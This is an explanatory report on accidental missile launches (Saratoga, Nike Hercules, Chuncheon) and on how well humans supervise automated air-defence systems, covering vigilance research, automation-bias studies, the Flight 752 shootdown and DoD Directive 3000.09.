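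Two of the crew were asleep in the missile mount because the ship was short of beds. One of them first assumed the call was an exercise, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night. A third sailor, the target operator, took his place beside the officers in the combat direction center, where he spent several minutes without a headset because his was missing.

| Time | What happened | What the officers meant | What the missile crew understood |
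| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23:38 | The tactical action officer urges the crew to hurry or he will call air defence stations | Get the drill started | Possibly an emergency |
| 23:52 | The target operator passes on three ships as targets | Exercise opponents | Hostile ships |
| 23:53 | The officers give permission to "arm and tune" | A step in the simulation | Prepare live missiles for firing |
| 00:03 | The tactical action officer gives the "free and take" order | A simulated attack | Permission to fire |

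When the order to arm and tune reached the mount, the radar operator asked, "Is this the real thing?" The target operator told him it was, without checking with either of the officers near him. One of the sailors then went to the launcher to make the missiles live and heard jets on deck preparing to take off, which added to the impression of a real fight. The first missile launched at 00:04:41 and the second two seconds later. When the target operator reported the firing, the reply was, "What do you mean, birds away?!" The missiles hit *Muavenet*'s bridge 17 seconds after launch.

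On *Saratoga*, the officers spoke every order in the sequence, and to the crew those words meant a live launch, but none of the officers had decided to fire. The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 was similar in this respect if the tactical director meant only to prepare the launchers. Automation had no part in the decision on *Saratoga*, though. People chose the targets, set the switches and pressed the button, so the system was in effect in manual mode.

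About 300 Turkish sailors sued the United States. According to *Aketepe v. United States* (Schlesinger, 1996), both sides agreed that no equipment had failed, and that the Navy had no standard procedure for such a drill and did not require anyone to repeat that it was one. They also agreed that the launch would probably not have happened if somebody had briefed the target operator, or if the officers had known what "arm and tune" meant. The appeals court ruled against the sailors in *Aktepe v. USA* (Black, 1997), holding that judges could not decide whether the Navy had been negligent without interfering in military training and foreign policy.

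Accounts differ on what *Saratoga*'s captain knew. Black wrote in his opinion that the captain approved the drill, but according to *The SARATOGA Incident*, an unsigned set of slides that cites the inquiry, he was neither informed nor aware of it. Naval Safety Command says only that he was not directly involved in the firing sequence and should have been, because he could have cancelled an erroneous command.

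### Nike Hercules in Okinawa and South Korea

Nike Hercules was an American anti-aircraft missile of the 1950s that could carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. On 19 June 1959, one fired by accident at Naha Air Base on Okinawa, which the United States then controlled. The battery was on "blue alert", meaning it was preparing missiles against a possible threat.

Zaha (2017), in *Former US soldier details account of 1959 Naha accidental nuke firing*, interviewed Robert Roepke, who had maintained the missiles at Naha. Roepke was checking the ignition system's connection when his instrument made a small sound indicating a fault. He told another soldier that he didn't think they should plug it in, and went to check another machine. Moments later the booster fired, and the missile flew low over the sea and sank. The soldier he had spoken to was killed at once, and a second man died a week later.

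The battery's daily report, which the US National Archives still holds, confirms part of this. It gives the cause of a soldier's death as "ignition of a Nike Hercules missile", according to *US Army veteran gives interview on 1959 Naha accidental nuke missile firing* (Zaha, 2017). The claim that the missile had a nuclear warhead comes from Roepke and other veterans. Some veterans blamed stray voltage during a circuit test, according to *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota). Stray voltage would explain both the warning sound and the ignition, but Zaha also describes a soldier's error in making the connection, and the ignition could have required both.

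The Nike Historical Society's *Inadvertent Nike Launch in S. Korea* (2023) collects veterans' memories of another launch, on 20 April 1967. A battery in South Korea had been tracking a North Korean fighter, and the crew had selected a missile to fire. After about 20 minutes they received the order to stand down, but the missile then took off. It broke up in the air and scattered parts over many square miles. According to a retired warrant officer, investigators did not blame the crew. Nobody on the website gives a technical cause.

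In December 1998 the *Washington Post* reported another accident in South Korea, near Incheon. A Nike Hercules launched inadvertently from a hilltop site and exploded over reclaimed land by the coast. Debris fell on residential areas, destroyed parked cars and broke windows.

### What a launch has to get past

The first safeguard is to separate training and testing from live operation, most reliably by making the missile unable to launch. The Christian Science Monitor's *NAVY RESTRICTS MISSILE SYSTEM* (1992) reports that after the *Saratoga* accident, the Navy ordered that certain components needed for firing be removed from Sea Sparrow systems. Without those components, a crew that misunderstands an order can't fire the missile. But the ship also loses that defence, and the Navy let commanders keep the system working where a ship needed it.

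On *Saratoga* the separation existed mainly in the exercise rules. The missiles were supposed to stay unused in their canisters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error*. According to the unsigned slides, the target operator's console was in training mode, but only because the normal mode kept setting off a buzzer. If that is right, training mode sounded like a safeguard but had no effect on the launcher.

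One argument for leaving some of the crew uninformed is that people who know they are in a drill may react differently from people who do not. Black pointed out that a court could not call this practice negligent without judging how closely training needs to simulate battle. But realism of this kind depends on what the crew believes, and would not have required live missiles in the launcher. *Saratoga*'s officers do not seem to have wanted to surprise the crew in this way anyway, since they assumed that everybody knew it was a drill.

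Taiwan's navy had a comparable accident in 2016. During a simulated exercise in harbour, a patrol ship launched a live anti-ship missile, which flew about 75 km and hit a fishing boat, killing one person. Although the missile was not an interceptor, its launch had to pass the same kinds of safeguards.

If a drill or test goes wrong, keys and inhibit switches can still block the launch. The fire inhibit switch on Aegis ships does this in hardware. On *Saratoga*, a sailor had to go to the launcher, set the arm/inhibit switches to "arm" and turn the safe/operate plugs to "operate" (eight switches and two plugs, according to the slides). The switches and plugs would probably have stopped a stray signal, but they could not stop a sailor who believed he had an order to fire.

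A launch key also helps only if it controls every path by which current can reach the rocket motor. In September 1982, the Danish frigate *Peder Skram* launched a Harpoon anti-ship missile during a training manoeuvre. The missile flew 34 km and destroyed four empty holiday cottages. The navy's investigators concluded that a technical malfunction had fired it without anyone activating the launch key.

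Two-person procedures require a second person to agree before a dangerous step. *Saratoga* had at least five people in the firing sequence, and none of them stopped the launch. The two in the mount could not find out who the ships were. Their circuit connected them only to the target operator, and the officers spoke to him on a different one, so he was the only link between the two groups. When the radar operator asked for confirmation, the answer came from the same person whose mistake the radar operator needed to detect.

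The court of inquiry recommended that crews repeat orders back to the person who gave them. Repeating an order catches misheard words, but here the officers had heard "arm and tune" correctly and did not know what it meant. The court therefore also recommended standard terms, and checklists that distinguish a drill from a live firing. It also recommended new control equipment so that the officers could stop a self-defence weapon directly instead of relying on the target operator.

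Crews also need to feel free to question an order. Naval Safety Command praises the two sailors in the mount for asking whether the firing was real. But Black wrote in her opinion that courts would impair military discipline, which depends on almost reflexive obedience, if they examined whether the crew should have demanded confirmation. Both concerns are reasonable, and a navy can partly reconcile them by requiring one confirmation, so that a sailor who asks is following procedure instead of resisting an order. At Naha, Roepke apparently had no such procedure to follow when he voiced his doubt, and he did not pursue it.

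A launcher in a less ready state needs more steps before it can fire, so a single fault is less likely to cause a launch. Patriot's standby state failed as a safeguard in 2003 because the order to leave it released an automatic engagement. According to the warrant officer, batteries went no higher than five-minute readiness after the Korean accident of 1967. An aircraft at 300 m/s covers 90 km in that time, so the added safety meant a significant delay in responding when fighters were regularly racing towards the border.

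The Naha accident, the Korean launch and the Patriot shootdown all happened while crews were changing the state of the launchers. Crews were preparing missiles at Naha, standing down in the Korean case and bringing launchers to ready in the Patriot case. Three accidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they give designers a reason to examine these transitions as carefully as the states before and after them.

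### After the motor fires

The remaining safeguards cannot prevent a launch, but they can limit the harm. The first is an arming device inside the missile, which is separate from the switches on the launcher. It typically keeps a physical barrier between the detonator and the main explosive until the missile has been accelerating for a certain time. This protects people if somebody drops a missile or a fire heats it. A device can distinguish a fall from a flight by the total speed gained:

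$$\Delta v = \int a\,dt$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. Suppose the device needs a gain of 50 m/s. A missile accelerating at ten times the force of gravity reaches that in about half a second, some 13 metres from the launcher. One that falls two metres on to concrete undergoes a violent but very brief shock, and it hits the ground at only about 6 m/s, so the device stays safe. (These are illustrative values for a simple device.)

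An arming device triggered by acceleration protects the people around the launcher much better than anyone further away, because an unordered launch produces the same acceleration as an ordered one and also arms the missile. The missiles launched from *Saratoga* flew normally, and their warheads exploded on *Muavenet*. The warhead at Naha did not explode, but this is weak evidence that an acceleration device worked, because the booster had fired and the missile had flown. That missile was a Nike Hercules, which normally exploded near its target on a radio command from the ground, and there is no sign that anyone sent one.

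Self-destruction is the last safeguard. It worked at Chuncheon, where the missile blew up about 3.5 seconds after launch. Yonhap reports that the Cheongung explodes if its guidance does not work properly after liftoff. That rule suits an unordered launch because the missile is unlikely to be receiving guidance to a target when nobody has started an engagement. The rule would not have helped *Muavenet*, because the *Saratoga* crew had given the missiles a target and guided them to it.

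Self-destruction can fail, as it did with the missile launched in Korea in 1967. Even when it works, debris can land in residential areas, which happened at Incheon. A missile that accelerates at 10 g for 3.5 seconds before exploding is by then about 600 metres away and moving at over 340 m/s, and its pieces keep moving. If it explodes earlier, the pieces are slower, but more of them fall on the crew.

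### Ranking the hazard

Engineers use MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, to decide how much protection a hazard needs. They rank the severity of the worst credible result, from negligible to catastrophic, and then the probability of that result, from improbable to frequent. Together, the rankings determine the level of risk and how senior an official must be to accept it. An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, so even a very unlikely unintended launch needs a formal decision on whether to accept the risk. The standard also calls for more thorough analysis and testing of software that has more control over dangerous equipment.

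The safeguards before launch make an accident less likely, while arming devices and self-destruction mainly make it less severe. Under the standard, engineers should first try to remove the hazard through design, then change the design to reduce the risk, then add safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last because they work only if people remember and follow them under pressure.

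By that ranking, the check at Chuncheon relied on the weakest kind of protection, because it depended on mechanics following a procedure and telling one another that they had done so. A test connection that could not carry a launch signal to a live missile would have removed the hazard, and an interlock on the laptop would have been next best. The Navy's first step after *Saratoga*, removing parts, ranked near the top, but many of the inquiry's lasting recommendations, such as checklists, standard terms and better courses, ranked near the bottom. Naval Safety Command reports that the Navy has since upgraded the hardware too, but that crews still have near misses from the same kinds of problems.

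### Three barriers and one shared cause

Engineers often add barriers because the probability of several independent failures is so small. Suppose that three barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which they have to prevent a launch, such as a maintenance test that sends a launch signal. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on one demand is

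$$p^3 = (10^{-3})^3 = 10^{-9}$$

or once in a billion. Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a false belief or a wet cable, defeats all three barriers once in 100,000 demands. With $q$ as the probability of that cause, the total is

$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^3 \approx 10^{-5} + 10^{-9}$$

The shared cause makes an unordered launch about 10,000 times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent. If a country's launchers face 10,000 demands a year in total, independent failures would cause an average of one unordered launch every 100,000 years, while the shared cause would produce one every ten years.

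| Change to the system | Probability of a launch per demand |
| --- | --- |
| Three barriers and the shared cause | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Each barrier made ten times more reliable | about 1 in 100,000 |
| A fourth barrier that the same cause also defeats | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Shared cause made ten times rarer | about 1 in 1 million |
| A fourth barrier that works independently and fails once in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 million |

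A misunderstanding about the cable at Chuncheon could have caused several safeguards to fail together. The published findings do not list the barriers in the procedure, but suppose there were three: the test cable, a second mechanic's check, and a rule against sending the signal while the missile was connected to the operational cable. If an unclear exchange led the mechanics to believe wrongly that somebody had swapped the cables, the test cable would not be in place, the second mechanic might see no reason to check, and the person at the laptop would think he was obeying the rule. The self-destruct mechanism did not depend on what the mechanics believed, so it still worked, although it could only limit the harm after launch.

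*Saratoga*'s eight switches and two plugs may have worked as ten separate barriers against a stray current, but one sailor acting on one order could remove all ten on the same trip. The people in the sequence were not independent checks either, because each sailor in the mount relied on the target operator's account of the situation.

A shared cause is hard to measure before it produces an accident. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Sea Sparrow had gone 17 years without a similar incident. If 100 ships had each held 50 drills a year over that period, they would have held 85,000 drills. Seeing no accidents in $n$ independent trials supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below about $3/n$, which here is one in 28,000. A shared cause that produced an accident once in 100,000 drills could have been present throughout those years without showing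 up in the Navy's accident record. To find one sooner, somebody would have to trace each barrier back to the people, cables and information it depends on, and check how many of the other barriers depend on them too.

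## How well people supervise automated air defence

The person supervising an automatic system is often the last barrier against a wrong launch. To stop one, the supervisor has to stay alert through long quiet periods, understand what the tracks on the display represent, notice that the machine has mislabelled one of them, and act within seconds. Failure at any of these steps lets the launch go ahead. A supervisor who succeeded at each of the four steps 90% of the time, independently, would stop only about two-thirds of wrong launches (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

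Hawley recalls that Major General Vane, who asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Researchers have studied how people handle long, uneventful monitoring for many more years than they have studied how people handle the sudden emergencies that interrupt it.

### Staying alert

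During the Second World War, British aircrews searching for submarines by radar were surprisingly unreliable, and psychologists began to study why. Norman Mackworth had people watch for brief, occasional signals, and reported in 1948 that they detected fewer as time went on, with a clear decline after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, includes results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Within two hours, the share detected fell from roughly 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

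A drop like this can have different causes. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of signals a person reports, $F$ is the share of harmless events he reports by mistake, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a supervisor stops 80% of launches at friendly aircraft and wrongly stops 5% of launches at real missiles, which gives a $d'$ of 2.49. If he becomes so reluctant to interfere that he wrongly stops only 0.1%, and his $d'$ stays the same, he will stop just 27% of the launches at friendly aircraft. He can still read the display as well as before, but he rarely acts on his doubts.

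Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which cause matters more. One team found that people became more cautious, while another found a real loss of sensitivity. The review adds that some people may look away or daydream, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes. In a 1969 experiment, targets made up between 2% and 36% of what people saw, and people reported a smaller share of them when they were rarer. In air defence, the computer's mistakes should be much rarer than 2%, so operators may miss an even larger share of them.

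Monotonous work is also tiring. Some psychologists had blamed the decline in vigilance on mindlessness, meaning that people stop putting effort into a dull task. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested this by measuring workload and stress, and concluded that vigilance declines because people cannot sustain the effort it requires. If this is right, a crew attacked after a quiet shift will not be rested.

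The decline does not always happen, though. In an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 48 men watched a simulated radar display for two hours and responded to ten small changes every half hour. Those with four or eight aircraft on the screen were as quick at the end as at the beginning. Only the group with 16 aircraft got worse over the session, and it was slower than the others throughout. Operators can apparently stay alert if the display is simple enough, at least for two hours with a change to detect every three minutes.

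Air defence crews have much less to find than the subjects of laboratory vigilance experiments. If a computer mislabels one friendly track in 1,000 and a crew follows 500 such tracks a day, the crew will meet an error every two days on average. Ordinary laboratory sessions are too short to measure vigilance under those conditions, but their results suggest that it would be poor. The Army had reason to know this long before it fielded Patriot, because its own air defence research unit at Fort Bliss, Texas, had carried out 14 experiments on how the task and the surroundings affect monitoring. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, by Bergum and Lehr, describes these experiments.

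### Understanding the display

An alert operator can still misunderstand the situation. Situation awareness, in the standard definition that Hawley uses, means perceiving what is there, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. A Patriot operator who sees a missile symbol has done only the first. The operator also has to know that the computer sometimes labels an aircraft as a missile, and what the track would do next if it were an aircraft.

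Patriot's developers left operators to catch the computer's errors, an approach Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Operators who take no part in routine engagements lose familiarity with the system, so they notice unusual events later and need longer to take control. Drills may hide the problem. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for crews' belief that they are ready for combat because they are good at the routines.

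This evidence comes from a case study with no comparison group, so Hawley's team could not measure how much each factor contributed. The account is more convincing because Hawley had set out the main warnings in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot", though Hawley is the only source for that remark. He concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error people will make with a system, but not when or how often.

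### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that people may follow a system even when other information contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator in semi-automatic mode who approves a shot at a mislabelled airliner makes an error of commission. In automatic mode, the system can fire the same shot if the operator does not intervene.

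Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied automation bias in military tasks with short deadlines. In one simulation, people supervised several drones at once, and those using management by exception, where the system acts unless somebody objects, showed signs of the bias. In tests of an aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, more automation did not necessarily improve people's performance. The aid was only a rough prototype, so these results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

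*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) used a military task and a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After giving an answer, they usually received a recommendation from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

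People's reliance on the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

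The curve counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is less direct evidence of automation bias than its name suggests. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates these from switches to a wrong answer. It gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier rounds, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex, age and practice performance.

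The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with their first answer, and civilians did so in 45.1%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was wrong. Together with the other figures, they imply that when the AI correctly disagreed, both groups rejected its advice more than eight times in ten. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but they acknowledge that some people may just have been confident in their first answer. They cite *Vincennes* as a real case of a crew rejecting correct information from its computer, although that crew seems to have misread and garbled the data more than distrusted it.

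The comparison also has weaknesses. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. The cadets also started out better at the task, averaging 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but West Point both selects and trains its students, so the study can't show that training made the difference.

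The order of events matters more for air defence. Participants made their own identification before hearing the machine's answer, whereas a Patriot operator usually sees the computer's label before forming any view. Seeing the label first probably makes it harder to disagree, so the survey may understate the bias. The survey also did not test errors of omission, the kind most like failing to stop an automatic launch. Its adviser was wrong about as often as it was right, whereas a good air defence computer is close to constantly accurate. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

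There appears to be no public experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests working air defence crews on their own equipment.

### What a supervisor adds when most tracks are friendly

How much a supervisor is worth depends on how many friendly aircraft there are for each missile. Suppose there are 1,000 friendly tracks for every real missile, and the computer correctly labels 95% of missiles and mislabels only 0.1% of friendly tracks. With $N$ friendly tracks per missile, the share of alarms that are real is

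$$P = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.001N}$$

For $N$ = 1,000 this comes to about 49%. A computer that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly aircraft would therefore still raise false alarms about half the time it raises one. The table shows what happens to 100 missiles and 100,000 friendly tracks if the system fires at every track that sets off an alarm unless someone stops it.

| | Missiles fired at | Friendly tracks fired at | Share of shots at real missiles |
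| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No supervisor** | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| **Stops 80% of false alarms and 5% of true ones** | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| **Stops 10% of false alarms and no true ones** | 95 | 90 | 51% |

Both supervisors would count as a human on the loop, but the second adds almost nothing. Automation bias would produce supervisors like him, and an inspector visiting on an ordinary day might not be able to tell the two apart.

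The first supervisor protects 80 friendly aircraft but lets about five more missiles through. On these numbers he is worth having unless a missile that gets through does more than about 17 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. That could be true of a missile aimed at a crowded city, but it is unlikely if the friendly aircraft is a full airliner.

In a raid with only ten friendly tracks per missile, about 99% of alarms are real. The same supervisor would save fewer than one friendly aircraft for every 100 missiles, but would still let about five more of them through. If both errors did equal harm, he would do more good than harm only when there were more than about 60 friendly tracks per missile. This calculation is the basis for the view that automatic fire suits a mass attack.

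The calculation assumes that the supervisor is equally skilled in both situations, which is doubtful. During a raid, he has less time for each alarm and more reason to believe it, while in a quiet week he has more time but is less alert. He may also be looking at the same faulty radar data as the computer, in which case he will tend to miss the errors it makes.

### Flight 752

The loss of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 suggests that automation bias is not the only problem, and that leaving the decision entirely to people would not be enough. On the morning of 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, the airliner took off from Tehran for Kyiv. An Iranian crew shot it down with a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. All 176 people on board died, and Iran took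 three days to admit shooting the airliner down.

Iran's civil aviation authority led the official investigation, because international rules assign it to the country where an aircraft crashes. According to its final report of March 2021, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away to the north-west would have appeared to be heading north-east. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the coordination centre. Procedure then required him to hold fire, but he fired a missile, and a second one about 30 seconds later.

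On this account, a person identified the target and chose to fire. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, which operated the Tor, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Tehran was not under attack, but the operator was expecting American retaliation, had a false bearing for the airliner and could not reach anyone who knew the departure schedule. Requiring a human decision did not help, because the operator had no better information than the machine.

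Ukraine rejected the report, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, said that it described the crew's errors without explaining why they happened. The report also left largely unexplained why Iran had kept its airspace open while its air defences were on high alert. Later in 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence of a premeditated attack but blamed senior Iranian officials for recklessness and incompetence. An Ontario court ruled that the shootdown was probably intentional, but Iran did not take part in the case, so nobody contested the evidence.

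These criticisms limit what the case can prove. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and outsiders could not question the operator or independently examine the vehicle. If the shootdown was deliberate, it is not evidence about misidentification. But the Canadian team's finding makes an error more likely, and some of the evidence for an error, such as the airliner's normal departure route and working transponder, does not depend on the Iranian report.

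More automation would not necessarily have saved the aircraft either, because a computer using the misaligned radar would have calculated the same wrong course. But a civil transponder sends an aircraft's identity and height, and neither depends on the radar's alignment. An interlock that checked for such a reply before launch might have prevented the shot. An enemy could imitate a civil transponder, so the check would need to prompt a second look instead of permanently blocking fire.

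One shootdown cannot show whether manual control is safer or more dangerous than automatic fire. That comparison would also require the number of airliners that crews have correctly left alone in each mode, which nobody has published.

### Training, rest and practice

The simplest remedies address the decline in vigilance during a watch. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it. Short shifts and regular breaks therefore have better experimental support than reminders to stay alert, although they require more trained operators.

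Feedback is harder to provide, because a crew may go months without a real error to catch. A commander could put simulated errors on the display during quiet periods. The 1969 experiment suggests that people would then report more of the real errors, but also raise more false alarms. The simulated tracks would also have to be kept reliably separate from live weapons, given what happened on *Saratoga*.

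Training crews to question the computer takes longer. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how the laboratory and the Army's air defence school tried it with soldiers from one Patriot unit. Experienced operators coached the soldiers through deliberate practice, which means repeated work on difficult cases rather than familiar drills. The results were positive, but the course's designers also evaluated it, and the article gives no scores. The Army later let units acquire the training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. Even a good course would not be enough by itself, since he estimates that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, and the Army usually moves them on sooner.

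If people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, as the two aircraft identification experiments suggest, a short course could leave operators more trusting of it than before. The West Point results are more encouraging, but cadets spend years there, so the results may not apply to short courses.

### Displays that show uncertainty

A display could show the operator how likely the computer's label is to be correct. In the West Point study, cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The comparable civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Information about reliability may therefore help trained people and do little for others. However, the researchers only described the adviser in general, and an air defence crew would need a separate confidence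 score for each aircraft.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, supports designs that make people check a system's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. On a Patriot console, a confidence score of 97% might discourage the operator from checking, while a line reading "speed too low for a ballistic missile" would give the operator something to verify. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing these two designs in air defence.

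The US Navy has tried redesigning displays around the way its officers think. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues first tested experienced officers in tense peacekeeping scenarios near a coast and found that officers using existing systems periodically lost awareness of the situation. The researchers then built a prototype that helped officers compare a track with familiar patterns and work out which explanation fitted the evidence. They studied it with eight experts, enough to find design faults but too few to estimate how many wrong launches it would prevent.

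### A second reviewer

A second supervisor would help greatly if they made different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example, one good supervisor reduces the shots at friendly aircraft from 100 to 20. A second of the same quality, working independently, would reduce them to four. The pair would also stop about nine of the 95 correct shots, and about 96% of the remaining shots would be at real missiles.

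If the second reviewer looks at the same display and already knows that a colleague has approved the shot, he might catch only 20% of the remaining errors instead of 80%. That leaves 16 shots at friendly aircraft, and the share of shots aimed at real missiles rises only from 82% to 84%. The crews involved in the second Patriot shootdown and the three officers on *Gettysburg* were closer to this case. A reviewer with separate information, such as a link to civilian air traffic control, would help more than another person in the same room. Two reviews also take longer than one, unless both people work at the same time.

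### Different automation for different targets

The base-rate calculation supports automatic fire when nearly every track is a missile, and human approval when most are friendly. Some Patriot units had continued to keep their launchers in standby to prevent automatic engagements, which Hawley thought a poor solution. The Army therefore added a feature called Weapon Safe, which suits situations where most tracks are friendly because it requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. In principle, bringing a launcher to ready would no longer release a shot by itself, as it could in 2003.

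Hawley writes that Weapon Safe has the effect of standby without its drawbacks. His team worked on the change, and he reports no test of how many errors it prevented. Weapon Safe gives the operator no extra time or information.

Setting the level of automation by type of target fails when the computer misidentifies the target, as it did in 2003. A commander could also set it by the expected mix of traffic, requiring human consent to fire while airliners are flying and allowing automatic fire during a raid, but someone would then have to recognise when the situation had changed. The two situations can also overlap, as they did in Tehran in January 2020, when the crew was ready for a raid while airliners were still taking off.

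## Rules on human judgement in defensive weapons

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in November 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, sets design, testing and training standards for all of them, and requires senior officials to approve some. It does not ban automatic fire or require a person to approve every shot. Most systems that defend a base or a ship against missiles do not need approval from senior officials.

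### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon designed to let operators end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find, track, identify and rank potential targets itself and time the shot.

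Semi-automatic mode therefore fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and automatic mode that of an operator-supervised autonomous one. The directive counts a weapon with both modes, such as Patriot, as autonomous even when its unit leaves it in semi-automatic mode.

The directive lets an operator select several targets at once if they form a "specific target group", such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets. An operator who approves fire at five rockets on the display has selected a group, but if a commander permits fire at any ballistic missile that appears tonight, the machine will select the targets. This distinction could matter for Iron Dome if one approval can cover several rockets.

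The definitions don't depend on how much the operator knows, so a hurried approval of a mislabelled track still counts as selecting the target.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive chiefly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The United States told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the word was flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. It also said that judgement over the use of force is not the same as manual control. On this reading, an Aegis captain exercises judgement by writing a doctrine statement months before the ship fires under it.

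The rule is flexible because requiring approval for each shot would make Phalanx useless in the last five seconds of a missile's flight. That flexibility also makes it hard to say when a unit has broken the rule.

Some supporting requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. That could prevent the kind of confusion that Hawley says led to the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. The services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement, which is where Hawley found Patriot units weakest.

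The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which include shots at friendly aircraft and civilians. It calls for an acceptable level of risk that still lets the weapon do its job, so it cannot be read as favoring a weapon that never fires.

### The senior review and who is exempt

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second review before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense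 can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

An operator-supervised weapon used for local defence is exempt from this review if it meets all of the following conditions. Its targets must be materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. It must be intended to stop an attack that leaves very little time to respond, or one large enough to saturate the defence. It must also protect either an installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, though the weapon can be elsewhere on a network. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

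Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review, trained operators and clear controls. The exemption removes one layer of approval.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much that layer achieves, or whether it has blocked any bad designs. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When Human Rights Watch and others asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, an official would not comment on individual weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson gave DefenseScoop much the same answer that September.

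According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new restriction.

### Patriot, Phalanx and an interceptor in orbit

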